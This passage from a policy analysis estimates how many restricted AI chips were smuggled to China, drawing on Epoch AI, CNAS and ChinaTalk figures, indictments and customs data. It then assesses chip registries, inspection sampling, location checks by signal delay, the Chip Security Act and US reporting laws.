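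Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Alibaba, which has a unit that was also listed, calls that listing "erroneous" and says the unit never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations when it bought servers. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says the chips never entered the country, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. If so, Singapore's import statistics would show nothing unusual.

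### The cases behind Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's April 2026 model begins with a list of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Eight others | 13,000 | 13,000 |
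| **Total, as published** | **157,000** | **282,000** |

The rows don't add up exactly because most of the figures are rounded. The first two cases make up 89% of the computing power. The smallest case involves a student with six chips.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

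Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) says the trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and Sun's sentencing hearing is set for September 2027, according to *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* (UA.News). Supermicro, which is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three. It said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme.

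Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China. The indictment gives dollar values, not chip counts, so Epoch AI assumed that half of the chips were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e, and the rest were H100s or similar. The only shipments that the indictment explicitly says reached China were $510 million of servers in April and May 2025. With the same mix of chips, that would be about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the figure in the table. Elsewhere, the indictment says the conspirators diverted "most" of the servers. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, which is a fair reading.

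The indictment also describes a way to defeat a material balance. In December 2025, prosecutors say, Sun helped set up dummy servers for a government inspector to count after the real ones had gone to China, so the count would have matched the books. Conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to move the serial-number labels.

### What the detection rate does to the total

To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI has to allow for false allegations, for chips that left their buyer but never reached China, and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

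**total smuggled = alleged diversion × share that really reached China ÷ share detected**

Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, with a 90% range of 61% to 94%. It treats the two largest cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, separately. For Megaspeed, it assumes that between zero and 50,000 chips reached China. If none did, and only half of the Supermicro servers arrived, the 282,000 H100e on the list would fall to about 100,000, even before the general discount for inaccurate reporting.

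The median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%. Epoch AI gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The table shows how much the estimate of diverted chips depends on the detection rate. The last column uses the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two largest cases.

| Detection rate | Every allegation true | 80% accuracy | 80% accuracy, midpoints for the two largest cases |
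|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 280,000 | 190,000 |

Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives 1.1 million H100e, about twice the model's median of 530,000 for this method. Most of the difference comes from the discounts, which lower the total to about 610,000. The rest arises because the model draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates a total, repeats this many times and takes the median. When some inputs have skewed ranges, that median can differ from the total calculated from the middle value of each input.

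The model's 90% range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the lowest and highest values in the last column. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could therefore account for nearly all of this range, and more detail about individual cases would narrow it only a little.

The evidence for the detection rate comes from other crimes. Epoch AI cites rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. That seems right for a scheme like the one in the Supermicro indictment, which allegedly began in 2023. But nobody has audited a random sample of chip buyers, as tax authorities can do with taxpayers to estimate how much evasion they miss, so a detection rate of 10% is hard to rule out.

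Analysts could estimate the detection rate for smuggled chips with the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Biologists mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose prosecutors identified 1,000 smuggled chips, reporters separately identified 500, and 50 were on both lists. Prosecutors would have found a tenth of the reporters' chips, so they would probably have found about a tenth of all smuggled chips, and the total would be around 10,000. Matching the lists requires serial numbers. The estimated total would be too low if reporters got their leads from court papers, because the lists would then overlap more than independent lists would.

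### Counting from the sellers in China

Epoch AI's second method starts at the other end of the trade, with sellers in China, who can advertise openly because resale there is legal. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. The calculation is:

**total smuggled = number of sellers × chips sold by each ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers**

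For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Values near the middle of those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes only about 82% of the chips pass through sellers that reporters could find, which raises the total to about 146,000. A few very large sellers would raise it further. In 2025, for instance, the *Financial Times* reported that a company called Gate of the Era had moved almost $400 million of chips in the three months after the H20 ban.

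This method gives about 700,000 H100e for the two years combined, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because the number of sellers and the amount they sell are both poorly known, and the errors multiply. The method could also count some chips twice. If one broker buys 500 chips from another and resells them, both can truthfully tell a reporter that they sold 500.

Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the cases. This gives its published estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate is close to the higher of the two medians, even though the lower one has more weight, because both distributions have a long upper tail. Suppose that each method is equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1.3 million. Each method's median is 500,000, but the average of one random draw from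 each has a median of 800,000.

Averaging also narrows the range, because the two methods rarely give extreme values at the same time. The narrower range is justified only if the methods tend to have different errors. But five of the 12 cases on the diversion list also appear in the evidence on resale, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

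### Three estimates with shared inputs

Epoch AI compares its estimate with two earlier ones. One comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took around 140,000 chips to China in 2024, but that the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The report's model covers two routes: shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy large quantities and re-export some of the chips.

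CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and its own estimate supports that. If 140,000 chips arrived in a year, 100,000 would be more than eight months' supply, unsold while buyers were paying a premium. Either the sellers exaggerated, several advertised the same chips, or far more than 140,000 chips were arriving.

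The table uses the median estimates. Epoch AI calculated CNAS's H100e figure.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | Uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and counted every chip as one H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, each equivalent to much less than one H100e. Using 103,000 H100e for 2024 instead of 140,000 would reduce ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to 415,000.

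For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips were Blackwells. Reports that B200s were widely available in China support that assumption. But estimates in H100e depend heavily on the mix of chip models, for which there is little evidence beyond sellers' claims and a few indictments.

The three estimates overlap, but they aren't independent. Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and most of its range for sales per seller from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's whole 2024 estimate. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also both used the Supermicro case and the *Financial Times* report. If CNAS misjudged the market in 2024, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records doesn't depend on any of these inputs, but it can't be used to separate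 smuggling from legal trade.

The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's 90% range for that year, 176,000 to 565,000, looks too narrow for an estimate that one indictment can change so much. Epoch AI's range of 189,000 to 1.29 million is more realistic.

### What public records show

C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit trade, searched public documents for individual purchases. In September 2026 it reported that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data showed another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

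These numbers are tiny compared with the estimates. If chips kept arriving at Epoch AI's average rate for 2025, about 150,000 would have entered China during the six and a half months that the contracts cover, and the 56 chips would be about one in 2,700 of them. At the price of about $30,000 per chip that the contracts imply, the 50 shipments would contain around 450 chips, or about one in 1,000 of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025.

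C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that a document named explicitly and sellers often hide restricted GPUs inside large orders for many products (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Private companies, which need far more chips than universities do, generally don't publish their purchase contracts.

The low count is therefore almost no help in judging whether the true total is 300,000 or 1.6 million. But the contracts for those 56 chips may be more useful to an export-control officer than a better estimate of the total, because they name the final buyers, whom the larger estimates can't identify. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

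### Nvidia's position and the evidence since 2025

Nvidia has the best records of where its chips first went, and its public position has changed a good deal. In May 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and that such systems were "fairly easy to keep track of" (Gill, *Jensen Huang Said Blackwell Racks Wouldn't Fit In A 'Pocket Or Backpack'*). Nvidia later called reports that smugglers had supplied Blackwells to DeepSeek "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware.

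Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed are hard to reconcile. It put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025. In mid-November it said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating. He also said Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, and that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). If Nvidia never opened those boxes, it claimed more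 than it knew in its November 2025 statement, and the lack of proof against Megaspeed is weak evidence that the chips stayed in Malaysia.

Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but he gave no number, and the estimates by Epoch AI and ChinaTalk stop at the end of 2025. Cases have continued to appear since then. For example, GZERO Media reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers, worth roughly $40 million, to China.

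Growth from 2024 to 2025 is a poor guide to 2026 because the incentives to smuggle have changed. The Commerce Department has approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s, to Chinese buyers, almost twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in the previous two years. If the approved chips arrive, Chinese companies will have less reason to smuggle H200s but about as much reason as before to smuggle Blackwells, so the number of smuggled chips could fall while their average computing power rises.

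## Tracing individual chips with registries, inspections and location checks

An investigator who knew exactly how many chips had been smuggled would still not know which ones to look for. If a data centre should hold 1,000 H200s and an inspector counts 990, the ten missing chips could have come from any delivery and any seller, so the inspector can question only the operator. The total can also be correct when chips are missing, if the operator has replaced them with older models.

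An inspector can compare a list of serial numbers with those in the racks. Any listed numbers not found there identify the missing chips, and sales records show who sold them and when they were delivered. Serial numbers can also link hardware found elsewhere to its buyer. When servers reportedly turned up in Shanghai, Gigabyte could trace their serial numbers to a Malaysian customer, but only because it had kept its own sales records. A chip registry would put such records in one place and add each later change of owner or location.

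### One chip's path through a registry

No government appears to run such a registry for AI chips yet. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that each entry could hold a unique identifier, the buyer's name and the country or site where the chip is in use. The table shows how such a registry would follow one chip from the packaging plant to the scrapyard.

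| Event | Who reports it | What changes in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and testing | Designer | Entry opens with serial number, model and date |
| Sale to a server maker | Both companies | Owner |
| Installation in a server | Server maker | Serial number of the server |
| Sale to a data centre abroad | Seller and buyer | Owner and country |
| Start of operation | Data-centre operator | Site |
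| Repair | Operator and repairer | Status, and serial number of any replacement |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | Owner, and country if the chip moves |
| Destruction | Owner and recycler | Entry closes |

The seller and the buyer both report each sale so that officials can compare the reports. If the seller reports delivering a chip in May and the buyer hasn't confirmed by July, officials know which chip is in doubt and whom to call. Customs mirror statistics compare two countries' totals in the same way, but officials can't tell from a gap between the totals which shipment caused it.

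Repairs are a likely source of innocent errors. A technician may replace a faulty GPU on a board of eight and return the old one to the manufacturer. If nobody reports the swap, the next inspector will find an unknown serial number in place of the expected one, as they would after a fraudulent substitution. Reports of destroyed chips leave more room for fraud, because an owner could report a working chip as scrap and sell it. Confirmation from the recycler would help if the recycler is honest.

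Tracing is most likely to fail at resale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how some data centres buy from Nvidia directly, some from server makers and some through distributors. There are only a few large distributors, but they usually sell to many small resellers around the world. US export rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the country, so a foreign reseller that sends it to a banned buyer breaks US law. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for that sale unless they knew of the reseller's plans, but they must inquire if they see warning signs.

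A duty to report lawful resales would be new. In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis assessed a possible US chip registry. It found precedents for making US companies report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for transfers between two foreign companies. It suggested expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rules, which extend US export controls to some goods made abroad, and cutting off companies that refused to report. It expected US allies to object.

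Shell companies that re-export chips often disappear afterwards, as Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The last registry entry for such a chip would name an owner that no longer exists. Investigators could still use the entry to find out who had sold chips to the company and what else it had bought.

A registry would also start with a large backlog of chips sold before it opened. Designers' and server makers' records could supply serial numbers and first buyers for many of them, but later owners would have to come forward. Until they did, anyone caught with an unregistered chip could say that it predated the registry. That excuse would not work for chip models released after the registry opened, and it would matter less each year. If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and no chips retire, chips sold before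 the registry opened would make up 38% of capacity after one year and 15% after two.

### What the main proposals would add

Convergence Analysis proposed a registry, mainly to enforce US export controls, in which companies would register chips at manufacture and report each transfer. The proposal left out security features inside the chip, which the group considered hard to implement and probably possible to bypass. The group expected registration to be simple because Nvidia and AMD held over 95% of the market, so only two or three American vendors would have to comply. That is less true now that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers. Huawei would also not report to an American registry.

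Fist and Grunewald (CNAS, 2023) paired a registry with random inspections. Without inspections, the records would be only as reliable as the companies that file them. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) treats both as steps towards an international agreement, starting with unique identifiers and a registry, followed by chain-of-custody records and random audits, and then by features built into the chips. Countries without certified regulation of advanced AI would not be allowed to import the most advanced chips.

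Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal is more ambitious, because it aims to check what chips have been used for as well as where they are. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software on each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model in training, and inspectors would examine the logs of a sample of chips for training that broke the rules. Inspectors would need a complete list of chips to draw that sample from, which gives Shavit one reason to want a registry. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry and warn that corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse it.

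Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use: deployable now, near-term (requiring engineering but no fundamental research), in need of research and development, or speculative. Avellar and Grunewald rate a partly overlapping set by effectiveness and by how much access inspectors would need.

| Method | Readiness (Ansari) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Access needed (Avellar and Grunewald) |
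|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | – | – |
| Tracing export documents | – | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | – | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Random return requests | – | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software | High | Not invasive |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs R&D | – | – |

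The readiness ratings assess technology, but a registry's main obstacles are legal. Any tax office could maintain a database of several million serial numbers, but it can also compel people to file, and a registry would need the same power. Ansari also rates trade data analysis as deployable now, which is true, but the Malaysian customs gap shows how little it can prove. Methods for checking what a chip has calculated are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and four more years for enough chips that support them to come into use.

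### How many chips an inspector must check

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large data centre, but they can learn a good deal from a random sample. Suppose that a share *d* of the chips on a list is missing. If an inspector picks one serial number at random, the chip is there with probability 1 − *d*. If the inspector picks *n* numbers, all of those chips are there with probability (1 − *d*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Otherwise there is at least one gap, so:

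**chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − d)^n**

If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that every check finds its chip in place is 0.99^299, or just under 0.05. The same formula gives the number of checks needed for other percentages.

| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
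| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If the gap were as large as the one reported at Megaspeed, 37%, seven checks would be enough.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. The formula treats each check as independent, which is nearly right when the list is much longer than the sample, so 299 checks work as well for two million chips as for 20,000. A short list needs slightly fewer checks. If ten chips are missing from a list of 1,000, 258 checks give the same 95% chance.

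The number of checks depends far more on how many places inspectors want to judge separately. A sample of 299 chips would test Malaysia as a whole, but testing each of its 55 operating data centres to the same standard would take up to 16,445 checks. The national sample is much cheaper and could still uncover a large diversion, though it might include only a few chips from the site responsible.

Chips may also be missing even when an inspection finds no gap. If 299 checks find none, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the chips are missing. In a fleet of 100,000, that could still be almost 1,000 chips, and that many H100s would exceed the licence threshold in the November 2026 rule.

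All of these figures depend on the list being accurate. If an operator leaves diverted chips off it, even checking every listed chip won't reveal the diversion. Avellar and Grunewald likewise point out that inspections in general can confirm that the right chips are present only if inspectors already have a record of which chips should be there. The Bureau of Industry and Security has licence applications and export filings, but these show cumulative past shipments rather than what a site holds today. Its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only "validated end users", data centres that the Bureau has approved in advance, must keep such logs and report twice a year.

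The inspector must also choose chips at random, because an operator who can steer the inspector to particular racks can hide any missing chips. To save time, an inspector might check five complete racks of 72 chips (360 in total) instead of 299 individual chips across a large site. But if the diverter removed whole racks, the five racks amount to only five independent checks. With 1% of racks missing, the chance of detecting the diversion falls from 95% to about 5%.

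Inspectors must also be able to tell the chip from a substitute. Prosecutors allege that conspirators in the Supermicro case showed an inspector substitute equipment. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of the company's staff, test whether equipment works and check labels for signs of tampering. If inspectors recognised only half of the substitutes, 299 checks would find a 1% gap 78% of the time, and they would need 598 checks to raise that to 95%. If they recognised none, a larger sample would not help.

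Honest sites will have gaps too. If one chip in 200 is away for repair and nobody has updated the list, 299 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors who find a single gap should therefore check the repair records before suspecting smuggling.

Site visits are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and suspicious cases. Video tours led by a remote auditor cost less, but operators could stage them or alter the picture with AI. Another option keeps the same random sampling but requires the owner to send the selected chips back at short notice. Experts can then examine them on their own premises, where substitution is much harder. The owner loses the use of the chips for a while, which is more disruptive in modern racks, where dozens of chips work together.

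### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location checks could reduce the number of visits. They use computers at known locations, called landmark servers. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip should have, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The delay therefore sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

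**maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed**

Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 8 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 4 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 800 kilometres from Singapore. Even at the full speed of light, the signal could have covered only 1,200 kilometres each way. The chip is therefore not in China, because even Hainan, the large island at the country's southern end, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds.

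The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore and much of Sumatra are also within 800 kilometres. A slower reply of 30 milliseconds wouldn't prove that the chip had left, either. It could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, including southern China, or it could be nearby on a congested network. An owner can also add delay, but can't make a signal travel faster than physics allows. The test therefore works well for clearing honest owners but poorly for proving that a dishonest owner has moved a chip.

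Landmarks in several places narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one. *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the precision of such methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative that uses past measurements to estimate the most likely location, which could help near a border. But that estimate depends on the network behaving normally, and IAPS notes that an adversary with an unusually fast private line could distort it. The maximum distance doesn't depend on normal traffic, so it is a safer basis for accusing or clearing someone.

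GPS is more precise but unsuitable here. Its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS says equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

The delay test also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone with physical access extracted it, another machine could answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead, and they re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. These results are promising but preliminary, because a registry would have to distinguish millions of chips of the same model.

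Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't reply to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald regard this as the method's main blind spot, and many diversions happen at this stage. A missing reply is useful only alongside a registry, which would show, for example, that a chip sold eight months ago for a Malaysian data centre has never replied. Inspectors could then start with the chips that haven't replied, and inspect a random sample of the others to check the system itself.

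### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a House version followed six days later. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, shortly after the Supermicro indictment.

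The bill is now close to becoming law. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill, and he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

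Eastland describes the current version as requiring a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps that choice, a company might comply by keeping good inventory records, without any signal tests. The act would then be the closest thing to a legal basis for a chip registry. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached banned users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the president signed the bill at the end of December and the 180-day deadline remained in the text, the requirement would begin around the end of June 2027.

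### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia has already built much of the technology. In December 2025 it announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring fleets of GPUs. The software can estimate which country a chip is in from network delays and the chip's signed proof of identity, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which cites Reuters.

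The operator installs a small program on each server. It reads the chips' condition and activity and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can see the whole fleet and download inventory reports. Nvidia says the program can't change the server's settings, and has published its source code so that customers can check. Once a day the service also verifies that each chip from the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its basic software. The inventory also covers Hopper chips such as the H100, but the service doesn't verify them.

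On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also promised to continue its own checks at customers' sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that the company has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to customers who ignore it.

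The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a little over 1% of the seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Huang said Nvidia had shipped outside China by late 2025. The requirement will increase coverage, but it leaves out buyers that aren't neoclouds, and a smuggler has no reason to install the program. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, a weaker safeguard than a check by a government or an independent auditor. The tool could still give a registry the current inventories that the Bureau lacks.

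*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that location tracking by signal delay would take two to four years, while an IAPS estimate quoted by Transformer was as little as six months. Nvidia had a product on general release within about a year, which settles part of the disagreement about timing. The short development time does not show that the product can resist tampering by a determined adversary.

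### Objections and replies

Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds. In August 2025, when some policymakers were calling for ways to switch off exported chips remotely, the company said its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). That is a strong argument against kill switches, but Transformer notes that location checks need neither a switch nor a backdoor. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the checks, says that a software update is enough and adds no weakness to the hardware. Customers may still worry that location checks will lead to stricter controls. IAPS itself discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip that couldn't prove its location, and a foreign government could reasonably see location checks as preparation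 for it.

Critics have also compared location checks with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for a backdoor into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress replies in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that a delay test doesn't reveal what a customer is doing with the chip, or even exactly where it is. This reply is convincing only for the test itself. A registry would hold more sensitive information because it would link owners to the number and type of their chips. Nvidia's tool also collects data on power and activity that a location check doesn't require.

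The signal tests seem cheap. IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A higher IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The top figure is about the price of 490 H200s, and less than 3% of the $450 million the administration has requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027. A trial on H100s used rented cloud servers, which could lower the cost further.

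These estimates leave out the paperwork for thousands of resellers and the staff needed to follow up on suspicious results. Industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" in July 2025, which may be true for small companies. A registry could spare these companies some work by accepting the serial-number lists that suppliers already send with deliveries.

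The same groups wanted a full technical review before any legislation because, they said, the methods were unproven. Working prototypes and Nvidia's own product have weakened that argument. Supporters don't claim that the checks are impossible to evade. AI Frontiers notes that if an owner delays a chip's replies to hide its location, the range of possible locations becomes suspiciously wide, which gives an inspector a reason to visit. No one has published a test on a large fleet that shows how often chips fail the check when their reported locations are true. With a million chips and one false alarm per thousand, officials would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate and might soon stop following them up.

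Some opponents fear that buyers will turn to Huawei to avoid American tracking. IAPS expects the opposite, because officials who can check where chips are have less need to ban sales to whole countries. Neither side has much evidence. The November 2026 licence requirements for South-east Asia give IAPS's argument some support, because buyers there now face a restriction that better tracking might have made unnecessary.

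### Monthly statistics as a by-product

A registry built for enforcement could also produce the monthly chip statistics that no government publishes. Each entry would already contain a date, a model, a country and an event, so a statistical office would only have to count the events. The table shows one month of these counts for an invented country.

| Registry events | Chips |
|---|---|
| In operation at the start of the month | 50,000 |
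| Newly installed | +4,000 |
| Back from repair | +200 |
| Removed for repair | −300 |
| Removed and sold abroad | −500 |
| Destroyed | −100 |
| **In operation at the end of the month** | **53,300** |

The office could also measure production by counting new serial numbers, and inventory by counting chips that have an owner but no site. It would count each chip once, however many borders the chip crossed, which avoids the double counting in customs data. It could break down the stock by model and age without sending out another form, and calculate how long chips last instead of assuming three or six years. A government could use the same totals in a treaty declaration. The registry would not measure chip-hours, though a tool like Nvidia's could add them.

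Late reports would make revisions necessary, as they do for cotton. More seriously, smuggled chips would stay in the registry at their last declared address, so the statistics would overstate the stock of the country they had left. Random audits could measure that error directly, so nobody would have to borrow a detection rate from other crimes. If inspectors checked 299 chips in the invented country and couldn't account for three, about 1% of the recorded stock would be missing, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 110 to 1,550 of the 53,300 chips.

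## Who must report, what stays confidential and what governments share

American law lets a statistical office count the entries in an enforcement registry, but it doesn't let export-control officers read the answers to a statistical survey. A government that wants figures on chips has to choose which legal power to collect them under before it writes a form, because that power determines who must answer and what officials may do with the answers.

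### Three American powers to demand figures

The Census Bureau runs its surveys under Title 13 of the US Code. A company faces a fine of up to $500 for refusing to answer a compulsory survey and up to $10,000 for deliberately giving a false answer. Officials may use the answers only for statistics and may not publish anything that identifies a company. An employee who leaks a company's answers can go to prison for up to five years. Other agencies, including the Energy Information Administration (EIA), can promise similar confidentiality under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002.

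The Defense Production Act gives the president a broader power, which the Bureau of Industry and Security now exercises. Officials can require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony to study whether American industry could support national defence, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Bureau regularly surveys important industries under this power, and Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) mentions a recent survey of chip companies. Deliberately refusing to answer is a crime. Before using the power, officials must define their inquiry's purpose and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years, so a permanent monthly series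 could lose its legal basis.

Export licensing works differently because the company applies to the government. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, an exporter must supply whatever the licence application requires, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. For most companies, the more immediate threat is that officials will refuse the licence.

| | Statistical survey | Industrial-base survey | Export licensing |
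|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Companies on the agency's list | Companies the Bureau selects | Companies that want to ship controlled goods |
| Maximum penalty | $500 for silence, $10,000 for a false answer (Census Bureau) | $10,000 and one year in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Permitted use | Statistics only | Studies and decisions about national defence | Licence decisions and enforcement |
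| Publication | Totals that identify nobody | No confidential answers, unless the president finds that secrecy harms national defence | No applications, unless the commerce secretary finds that release serves the national interest |

### Why a survey answer cannot catch a smuggler

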